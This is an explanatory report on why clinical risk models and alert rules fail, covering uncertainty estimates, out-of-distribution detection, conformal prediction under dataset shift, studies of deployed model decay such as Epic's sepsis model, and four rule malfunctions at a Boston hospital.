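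If the lactate feed stopped and the software filled in 1.0 for everyone, this simple model would at least stop producing alerts, because nobody's risk could exceed 10%. The rule's alerts would stop too. If the software filled in 2.0, however, everyone with a culture order would get a risk of 16.8% and an alert from the model, while the rule would still produce none. A model with dozens of inputs would also keep producing alerts based on its other inputs.

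Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe predicting without enough information as an "unsafe failure mode". Their example is a program that predicts a low risk because relevant data are missing. They recommend that a system refuse to predict when it lacks inputs, has low confidence or detects an unfamiliar patient. Missing inputs are easy to detect if the software records which values it filled in. Detecting the other two conditions requires reliable measures of confidence and familiarity.

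### Why 50% does not mean "don't know"

A predicted risk is subject to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcome. Patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, which more data could reduce. How close a prediction is to 50%, or to 0% or 100%, does not measure epistemic uncertainty, so it is not a reliable sign of whether the model suits the patient.

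The invented model gives a risk of 50% to a patient with a culture order and a lactate of about 4.7. If the training data included thousands of such patients and half of them developed sepsis, that prediction is correct and well supported. But the model might also predict a risk of 2% for a patient unlike any in the training data.

A common measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the more likely outcome. If the predicted risk of sepsis is 40%, the probability of no sepsis is 60%, so confidence is 60%. When the lactate feed fails and the same patient's predicted risk falls to 10%, confidence rises to 90%. In the unit fault, confidence rises from 94.3% to 99.9%. Because both faults raise confidence, an alarm set for low confidence would not detect them.

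### Asking several models

To try to measure the uncertainty that comes from limited training data, a developer can train an ensemble of several models, perhaps on different samples of the patients, and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. Bayesian methods do something similar with a single model. They estimate a range of plausible values for each weight, rather than one value, and compare the resulting predictions. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation by randomly switching off parts of a neural network and repeating the prediction.

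But an ensemble's predictions can be close together and still wrong. Suppose two refits of the sepsis model differ only in the lactate weight, 0.5 in one and 0.7 in the other. For a patient with a lactate of 4 and no culture, they predict 11.9% and 23.1%. If a unit fault turns a lactate of 2 into 18, they predict 99.3% and 99.98%. The logits are further apart, but both are so high that the probabilities are nearly equal. The spread of the predictions therefore indicates much less uncertainty for the corrupted record than for the genuine one.

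Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, found this pattern in real patient records. Their data came from two American intensive-care databases: MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at one Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at many hospitals. They used the first 48 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The inputs were 588 summaries of 14 measurements, such as the average heart rate or the lowest blood pressure. They compared logistic regression, single neural networks, Bayesian networks and three kinds of ensemble. Most of these models predicted death reasonably well, with an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.85.

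Ulmer and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates with a second AUROC, which is the chance that a random out-of-distribution patient gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. A value below 0.5 means the method tends to be more certain about the unfamiliar patients.

In the first test, researchers multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and repeated this for 100 inputs. A useful warning should get stronger as the error grows, but for most of the methods it got weaker, and the AUROC for detecting the altered data fell far below 0.5. Two exceptions were an ensemble whose training kept its members different from one another and a Bayesian network called Bayes-by-Backprop. However, the Bayesian network was poor at predicting death, with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.63.

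The second test left out groups of patients during training, such as emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, then checked whether the methods recognised them as unfamiliar. No method reliably recognised any group except newborns in MIMIC-III, whose data differ greatly from those of adults. For many groups, this may be harmless because a model can work well for patients it wasn't trained on. But for emergency admissions, the models predicted deaths with an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74, clearly worse than for patients in general, and the uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing. Ulmer and colleagues note that a hospital would have to treat several such patients before anyone realised that performance had declined.

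The third test trained models on one database and tested them on the other. Some ensembles and Bayesian methods trained on MIMIC-III could detect that eICU patients came from outside their training data, but those trained on eICU could not do the same for MIMIC-III patients. In both directions, the models predicted death about as well as usual for patients from the other database, yet a perfect detector would have flagged every one of these patients.

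### Modelling the inputs instead

A density model is trained without the outcome and learns how common each combination of inputs is in the training data. One version, the autoencoder, compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. It learns to do this well for familiar patients, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one, and the inputs with the largest errors indicate what is unusual about the record. Another version, the normalising flow, learns a transformation that turns the training data into a simple bell-shaped distribution, and uses it to compute how likely a new record is.

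Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) report the most encouraging results in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*. They tested six detectors on data from an Amsterdam intensive care unit, where the intended risk model would predict death or readmission within seven days of discharge. That model is meant for use on a patient's last day in the unit, so patients still far from discharge should count as unfamiliar. One detector, the normalising flow, separated patients four to five days from discharge almost perfectly from those on their last day. It also detected patients on drugs that support the heart and blood pressure, with an AUROC as high as 0.97 to 0.98.

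The study also tested a disease absent from its database, which covers 2003 to 2016, using 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 140 with suspected COVID-19 from the same unit. The flow reached an AUROC above 0.90 for both groups, while three simpler density models were above 0.70 for the confirmed cases. However, years separate the COVID patients from the others, so the flow may have responded partly to changes in care or record keeping. The study measured whether a detector recognised the groups, but not whether a risk model would have been wrong about them.

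*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) makes a broader comparison, using 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. It tests 7 density models and 17 detectors that attach to an existing neural network. Some of the 17 use the network's confidence, and others measure how far a patient is from the training patients. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar patients from familiar ones. The last column uses the confidence of the simplest of the study's three networks.

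| Training data | Unfamiliar patients | Best detector | Normalising flow | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | from MIMIC-IV | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MIMIC-IV | from eICU | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| MIMIC-IV | first treated in another care unit | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| eICU | of another ethnicity | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| eICU | of another age group | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| eICU | with one input multiplied by 10 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
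| eICU | with one input multiplied by 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.14 |

The right detector easily recognised patients from the other database, but patients who differed only in age or ethnicity were nearly impossible to recognise. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the groups may overlap too much. Overlap can't explain the weak results when an input was multiplied by 10, a change that is certainly abnormal and about the size of the lactate unit fault. Even the best detector of this change had an AUROC of only 0.84, and 0.78 in MIMIC-IV.

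The network's confidence was misleading in several tests. In one, its value of 0.13 means that it was usually more confident about patients from the other database than about patients from its own. A transformer, a newer type of network, did better in the same test, with 0.66. The flow, which had done well in Amsterdam, was among the best detectors in some tests and among the worst in others, and a hospital couldn't have known in advance which result it would get. The three studies aren't fully independent, since Giovanni Cinà is an author of all of them.

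Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if out-of-distribution patients are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are out-of-distribution, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others (an AUROC of roughly 0.93). It produces 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its warnings are correct. Zadorozhny and colleagues also warn that when an outcome is rare in the training data, a density model can mistake patients with that outcome for out-of-distribution ones. A sepsis model that withheld its prediction for flagged patients could therefore give no prediction for some of the sickest.

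### Newer models

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, a recent type of model for tables of data, read a set of labelled examples, called the context, each time they make a prediction. They aren't fitted to a hospital's own patients. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied whether such models can recognise rows of an unknown category without rejecting familiar categories from a new source, such as a new user or seller. A hospital with a new group of patients faces a similar problem, though the study was not a clinical trial of the method.

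These models can become less confident away from their examples, whereas a ReLU network becomes more confident. In a table of gesture data, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known categories from familiar sources, 0.51 for the same categories from new sources, and 0.76 for a category it had never seen. An alarm based on low confidence would therefore have rejected known categories from new sources before the unseen category, which the model could not classify correctly.

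When Wu and colleagues tested eight detectors on data from new sources, their AUROC fell by 5 to 16 points. Earlier tests had hidden this weakness because they split the data at random, so rows from the same source appeared in both the context and the test. Wu and colleagues' remedy is to remove some sources from the context, measure how unfamiliar the rows from those sources look, and use that as the standard for judging new rows. This method beat 16 other detectors across 14 tables. A hospital group could perhaps do the same by leaving out one hospital at a time, but it would need data from several hospitals.

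Language models can predict risk from clinical text, as *CURA* (2026) discusses, and can also summarise patients' records. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao and Soni, 2026) uses signals inside a language model to estimate uncertainty for each word or word fragment of a clinical summary. On two expert-annotated datasets, the method found problematic passages better than eight alternatives. This could help a doctor spot a statement that the patient's record doesn't support. Recognising a patient whose predicted risk is wrong is a different task, because a doctor can check a summary against the record straight away but has no such immediate check for a predicted risk.

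### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the correct one. It can be added to almost any model. For a sepsis model, the set can contain "sepsis", "no sepsis", both or neither. A set with both answers shows that the prediction is uncertain.

To build the sets, a developer needs a calibration sample, a group of patients with known outcomes whom the model was not trained on. Each patient's error score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the model gave a patient a 40% risk of sepsis and sepsis developed, the score is 0.6. With 99 patients and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. For a new patient, the set includes every outcome whose score would be at or below that cut-off.

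The guarantee follows from a counting argument. The new patient's score brings the total to 100. If the new patient is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that the order in which the patients arrived makes no difference to the probabilities, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90% (or slightly more if there are ties). The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets will be larger or less useful.

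Dataset shift removes exchangeability. Suppose the set includes every label that scores 0.7 or less. The patient with a lactate of 4 and a culture order has a predicted risk of 40%, so "sepsis" scores 0.6, "no sepsis" scores 0.4, and the set contains both. If the lactate feed then fails and the predicted risk falls to 10%, "sepsis" scores 0.9 and drops out. The fault has replaced an uncertain result with a definite "no sepsis" that may be wrong.

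A change in prevalence alone can break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this by resampling a test set to change the proportions of diagnoses. The images and the model stayed the same, but coverage, the share of prediction sets that include the true diagnosis, no longer met its target. One reason is that the guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, sets that always contain only "no sepsis" have 95% coverage and miss every case.

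*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example. Eniolade trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease using data on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. He then applied the models to 97 patients in Boston, 23.7% of whom had it. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so he filled them with typical values from India. Coverage fell from 80–98% in Vellore to 21–25% in Boston, against a target of 90%.

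The sets gave little warning of this. With logistic regression, every Boston patient got a set with exactly one answer, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. Gradient boosting gave about half the patients an empty set, which at least suggests a problem. Eniolade describes the exercise as a stress test. It had so few patients and so many missing inputs that it is a poor guide to what would happen in practice.

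*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic picture. The researchers predicted deaths in intensive care for 106,488 patients at 82 eICU hospitals, and always tested at hospitals that had supplied neither training nor calibration data. Hospitals differ in what they measure, so the researchers divided patients by whether a particular measurement was on record and looked at the group whose coverage was further from the 90% target. With ordinary conformal prediction, that group's coverage missed the target by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points between hospitals, and by 6 to 8 points between care units in the Boston hospital. The guarantee failed in both cases, but by much less than in the kidney study.

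Separate cut-offs for patients with and without the measurement reduced the error by a median of 1.9 points. Much of this gain disappeared when You and colleagues measured the error at each eICU hospital separately, and for gradient boosting the error rose slightly. Pooled figures can hide errors that cancel out. For example, if the target is 90% and two hospitals of the same size have coverage of 95% and 85%, their average meets the target exactly. A hospital that buys a model with a coverage guarantee still has to check the coverage among its own patients.

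A hospital can repair the sets when the data have shifted. If it knows the new proportions of each diagnosis, it can reweight the calibration sample to match them. If it doesn't know what has changed, it can use adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the cut-off based on whether recent sets included the correct diagnosis. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this method on business data from the COVID-19 period and found that it restored average coverage even under severe shift, but made the sets much less informative. The method also needs a steady supply of outcome labels, so it can't warn about the first patients affected by a fault.

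## How often and how far do deployed models decay?

A hospital that can't rely on a model's uncertainty estimates has to compare the model's predictions with patient outcomes. Researchers have done this for various models over periods of about two to ten years. AUROC fell by between 0 and about 0.09, and calibration often got much worse. Nobody knows how common such decay is among all the models that hospitals use.

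What a study can show about decay depends on its design. In a test on later years, researchers fit a model to old records and apply it to newer ones from the same hospitals. This shows how the model would have performed if the hospitals had kept using it unchanged. In a test at a new site, they apply the model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. A bad result there may not be due to decay, since the model may never have suited that hospital. Following a model in live use is the closest to a direct test of decay after deployment, but staff see the predictions and act on them, which can change the outcomes that researchers use to check the model.

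### Old models and newer patients

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies that tested models on years of data collected after the training data. In the first, Davis and colleagues (2017) fitted seven models to 2003 admissions at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict kidney injuries that patients develop in hospital. They used methods that included logistic regression, random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks, and tested the models on each year up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but all seven models increasingly overestimated the risk.

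Over the same period, the share of patients with such an injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If nothing else had changed, this drop would have multiplied every patient's odds by 0.79, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% would have had a true risk of 16.5%. But the patients were also older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

The fitting method made some difference. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, covers the kidney models and a second set that predicted death within 30 days of admission. Models fitted by every method kept their discrimination and lost calibration, but random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regression models.

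The second test concerns EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The score predicted 1.4 times as many deaths as occurred at the start and 2.7 times as many by the end. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

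The two averages moved in opposite directions, probably for related reasons. Anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on older and sicker patients. The score gave those patients high risks based on past outcomes for similar patients. By 2011, a surgical unit with average results would have looked excellent when it compared its deaths with the score's predictions. Repeated recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs to match observed frequencies, can correct this kind of error.

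Discrimination can also worsen. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, divided into four periods between 2008 and 2019. Four hours after a patient arrived in intensive care, neural networks predicted death within a week, a long stay, the start of mechanical ventilation within a day, and sepsis within a week. Each period had 9,000 to 10,300 patients. The sepsis predictions covered only 5,400 to 7,200 per period because they excluded patients who already had sepsis.

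To measure decay, they compared a network trained on data from 2008–2010 with one trained on data from 2017–2019, testing both on patients from 2017–2019. This is a better measure than following one model's AUROC over time, which can fall just because patients have become more alike, as the example of the 300 patients showed. That change would affect both networks equally. The gap in AUROC was largest for sepsis, at 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101), and smaller for death and ventilation.

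Guo and colleagues expressed the drop of 0.090 as a number of patients. About 11 of every 100 people admitted to intensive care develop sepsis, and the old network would miss roughly one more of those 11 in 2017–2019 than it had in 2008–2010. Clinicians would be unlikely to notice one extra missed case per 100 admissions, especially since the network already missed some in 2008–2010.

The researchers also tried to prevent the decay by training networks to rely on patterns that hold in every period. One method makes the network's internal summaries of patients have the same average and spread in each period. Another gives extra weight to the period where the network's errors are largest. They trained these networks on data from 2008–2016, sometimes adding as many as 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 without their outcomes, and compared them with a network trained normally on 2008–2016. A few did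 slightly better and others slightly worse, but no method reliably made the networks more robust.

Newer data helped more than sophisticated training methods. Adding data from 2011–2016 to the ordinary network's training set raised its AUROC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049. It still scored up to 0.071 lower than a network trained only on 2017–2019 data, even though that network learned from fewer than half as many patients. The exceptions were predictions of death and ventilation, where including the older data did little harm.

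### Two German hospitals

Some models hold up well. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and a heart and diabetes centre in Germany, using data from 189,775 and 180,976 hospital stays. The researchers trained the models on earlier years and tested them on 2018–2021 at the community hospital and 2019–2021 at the heart centre. The study simulated deployment with old records, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about live use.

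None of the six models showed a statistically significant change in AUROC between years. Calibration shifted for sepsis at both hospitals and for delirium at the community hospital, but not for kidney injury. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect the outcome labels explain the difference. They identified kidney injury from laboratory values but sepsis and delirium from diagnosis codes, which depend on coding habits.

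The sepsis model's alert rate rose at the community hospital, even though the alert thresholds never changed. The model flagged 11.9% of stays there in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021. The share of stays with sepsis was 1.7% in both years, and the AUROC barely moved, from 0.963 to 0.956. Per 1,000 stays, alerts rose from 119 to 172 for the same number of sepsis cases, about 17. The researchers link the rise to the growing number of observations in patients' records, but records also grew at the heart centre, where the model flagged about 12.8% of stays in both 2019 and 2021.

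Despite the extra alerts, the study concludes that the models remained as useful as before. It bases this on net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones at a discount set by the alert threshold:

net benefit = (correct alerts / patients) − (false alerts / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold as a probability. For sepsis at the community hospital it was 2.67%, so t / (1 − t) is 0.027, and about 36 false alerts cancel out one correct one. Even if all 53 extra alerts per 1,000 stays were false, they would count only as much as losing about 1.5 correct alerts. A ward that has to respond to every alert might weigh false alerts differently.

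The sepsis model's AUROC of about 0.96 also warrants some caution. The diagnosis codes gave no time of onset, so the researchers scored each patient at the end of the stay, when the record could contain signs of sepsis and its treatment. They removed inputs that obviously followed the diagnosis, but some traces of it probably remained. Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus, which sells hospital software.

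### Models at new hospitals

A model can lose more performance when it is moved to a new setting than over several years of use in one place. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in their development data and 0.64 in new data, or 0.68 after adjusting for differences between the patients. About a third of the fall therefore came from testing the models on patients who were more alike, as people in clinical trials tend to be, rather than from the models having learned the wrong relationships.

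Calibration varies even more from place to place. One model predicted deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19, and researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, there were 65 deaths for every 100 it predicted. From the spread of the results, the researchers estimated that a new hospital could expect between 23 and 189 deaths per 100 predicted. The plausible range for the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.87.

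A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated, as a recent cancer study shows. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a random forest that predicts which thyroid cancers will not respond to radioactive iodine. At an outside hospital, it ranked patients very well, with an AUROC near 0.90, but its calibration slope was only 0.304, and there were 61 cases for every 100 predicted. These results come from a single hospital, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

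### Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is the most closely studied example of a model that did worse at new hospitals. Epic's own tests at three sites found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83. An independent validation at the University of Michigan, published in 2021, found 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found 0.65. Nearly all the variation between the studies came from real differences between hospitals or methods, not chance, so the pooled figure is not a good guide to performance at any one hospital. Published values range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

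The lowest of those values comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians suspected it. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. It used each patient's highest score before a cutoff as the model's prediction, and compared several cutoffs. The strictest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, because such an order suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended for this version of the model.

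| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of suspicion or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% in the hospital as a whole, so picking patients at random would have worked about as well. The choice of stopping point matters so much because, in 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal definition.

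Blood cultures made the biggest difference of the four. When the researchers counted only predictions made before someone ordered a culture, the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.61 when the cutoff was an order for fluids. This is what one would expect if the model, like the invented one, drew much of its accuracy from the orders of worried doctors. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) that she and her colleagues suspected this.

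The figure of 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's performance. A patient whom doctors treat within a few hours has had few scores by then, and the highest of a few scores tends to be lower than the highest of many. Patients without sepsis often had several days to reach a high score. An Epic spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that organisations with other workflows had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. That could be true even if the model's AUROC is poor, for example if its alerts prompted doctors to treat patients sooner when they already suspected sepsis.

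Kamran and colleagues compared different hours of the same hospital stays, so their result is not evidence of decay over time. It does show how a model can look accurate in one evaluation and nearly useless in another, with no change to the model or the patients. It also shows a weakness that could lead to decay if ordering habits change, as they did in the invented hospital that made cultures routine.

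The second version of Epic's sepsis model no longer uses antibiotics as an input, and each customer can refit it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared both versions on the same patients at four health systems, with the old one hidden from staff. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. For scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

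Differences between hospitals remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have needed 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis had no usable prediction because they met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation.

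All four systems had just refitted the model, and the study began as soon as they switched it on. The results therefore don't measure how well the model works after several years of changes in laboratory machines, ordering habits and patients.

### Models followed in live use

An earlier comparison measured the accuracy of the German study's models on old records and in live use. The AUROC at discharge, averaged over the three conditions and the hospitals, was 0.948 on old records and 0.942 in live use. Moving from stored data to a working hospital system barely reduced accuracy in that case, but the comparison provides little evidence about later performance.

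Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after their introduction. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time. System A predicts transfer to intensive care within 24 hours and made 1.24 million predictions for 105,000 patients. System B predicts sepsis in the emergency department and on the wards. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MRI scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days.

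The table gives three values for each system, for the validation before launch, the first six months of use, and all later months.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D: imaging | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

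In System A, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, which is within the margin of error. The calibration slope fell to 0.88 (confidence interval 0.82 to 0.94), so the predictions had clearly become too extreme. Someone who tracked only the AUROC would have missed this. System B behaved similarly.

The later slope of 0.71 came with an intercept of −0.36. If both numbers describe the same line, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had a true risk of about 41%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% had a true risk of about 8%. But statisticians often estimate the intercept separately, with the slope held at 1, in which case −0.36 means that the predicted odds were about 1.4 times too high overall. Kopanitsa doesn't specify which method he used. The difference matters to a hospital because, under the first interpretation, the model underestimated the risk for many low-risk patients.

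The article describes calibration as the earliest and most consistent sign of trouble, which is fair for Systems A and B but not for System D. System D's AUROC fell by 0.07, the largest drop of the four, while its calibration slope fell the least. Its AUROC had already dropped by 0.03 in the first six months, when the confidence interval for its slope still included 1.

The study also found that the falling slope was more strongly associated with missing and late inputs, which a hospital can see without waiting for outcomes, than with changes in patients' age, sex or other characteristics. This does not establish that the missing data caused the decay. Staff who acted on a warning may also have prevented some of the intensive-care transfers that System A predicted, which would make correct predictions look too high.

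Kopanitsa carried out the study alone, at a single organisation. He anonymised the systems and had to restrict access to the data, so outsiders can't easily check the results. He also left out any system that the organisation had retrained or given a new threshold. He calls the work a conceptual and methodological contribution rather than a definitive evaluation, and warns against treating its rates of decay as universal.

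### Calibration often moves first

In several of these studies, calibration was more fragile than the model's ranking of patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the wider literature, for changes of both place and time. One reason is that a shift in prevalence worsens calibration but not ranking, as does a treatment that lowers every patient's odds by the same factor.

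Calibration can change more than discrimination without changing first. During about a decade of study, the kidney models and EuroSCORE lost calibration but their AUROC held, so there was no fall in discrimination for the calibration loss to precede. The German sepsis models behaved similarly over a shorter period. The evidence that calibration gives an early warning of falling discrimination comes mainly from Systems A and B, which Kopanitsa followed month by month. Guo's sepsis network and System D show that a hospital can't rely on calibration checks alone to detect when a model ranks patients less accurately.

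### The sepsis alerts of spring 2020

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from Epic's first sepsis model because nurses reported too many alerts. To check the nurses' report, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts across four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

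Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634). Part of this rise was to be expected, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which cut the number of patients by 35% and left a sicker group. If the hospitals had lost only patients who triggered no alerts, the share would have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also rose by 43%, and it was higher still two weeks later. The increase was more consistent at larger hospitals than at smaller ones.

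The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so this episode may have been a case of dataset shift, as people often claim, but the study doesn't confirm it. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave of COVID-19 needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts could have been for people in danger. Even correct alerts may have been of little use, since hospitals had designed their response to them around bacterial sepsis. The study does establish that the workload grew sharply and that nurses noticed within weeks.

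The pandemic brought no such surge in sepsis alerts at the two German hospitals in 2020 or 2021. At the community hospital, the share of flagged stays had been rising by one to three percentage points a year since before the pandemic. A rise that slow is much less likely to prompt a complaint than a doubling within six weeks.

### Why there is no failure rate

The published cases can't show what share of deployed models fail within a given time, because researchers did not choose them at random from the models in use. Researchers have more reason to publish a dramatic failure, or a good result for a new model, than a hospital's check that found nothing unusual. Van Calster and colleagues warn that journals encourage selective reporting when they require every new model to come with a test on outside data, since its developers can report only the setting where it did well.

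There are also far more models in use than anyone has followed. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The main study of the second version covers four health systems. Many hospitals also adjust their models over time, and studies of unchanged models would give the wrong rate of decay for these.

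Even in a complete survey, the failure rate would depend heavily on the definition of failure. If a model fails when its AUROC drops by at least 0.05, Systems B and D failed, a rate of 50%. The rate is also 50% if a model fails when its calibration slope falls below 0.8, but the failures are then Systems A and B. Only System B meets both conditions, so requiring both lowers the rate to 25%. Counting any statistically clear loss of calibration raises it to 100%, because all four systems had one.

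## How do rules fail, and who notices?

Clinical rules can stop working without anyone deciding to change them. People edit them by accident, and the drug codes, software and outside services they depend on can change.

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues traced four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The hospital had written its own outpatient record software, so the researchers could read the source code and alert logs and interview the developers. To estimate how many alerts each fault had added or removed, they fitted a model to the daily alert counts from normal periods, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. They then compared its predictions with the actual counts.

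### Four faults at one hospital

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, often damages the thyroid. The hospital therefore had a rule that triggered an alert if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had no thyroid test in the past year. The rule recognised the drug by its internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. In February 2013 Adam Wright happened to choose this alert to demonstrate the software, and it failed to appear for several test patients. Staff fixed the rule the next day.

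This discovery led the team to plot the daily counts of all 201 active alerts. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, and the reminders for other ages had continued as normal. The hospital's change log showed no edit to the rule since 2006, and a second, automatic log was faulty, so the team restored old backup tapes to find the cause. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, on the child's sex and smoking status, without saying which values to match. The software treated an empty condition as false, so no child could meet the rule. The researchers suspect that an analyst had opened the wrong rule. Somebody later removed the two conditions, again without leaving a record.

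The third fault came from a software upgrade in which programmers tidied the reminder code. The change was not meant to affect the alerts, but it made them appear for the wrong patients, often several times over. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed alerts for mammograms, Pap smears and a cholesterol test.

The fourth fault affected a reminder to prescribe an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, to patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The rule used an outside service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After a server restart, a database problem caused the service to identify none, so every patient with coronary artery disease appeared to be untreated.

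| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | drug code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | 39 months | by chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test at age two | accidental edit | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | researchers plotted old counts |
| All reminders | software upgrade | 859,182 extra alerts | a few days | users complained at once |
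| Antiplatelet drug for heart disease | failed outside service | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | users complained almost at once |

These figures count alerts, and one patient can trigger the same alert many times, so the number of patients affected was smaller.

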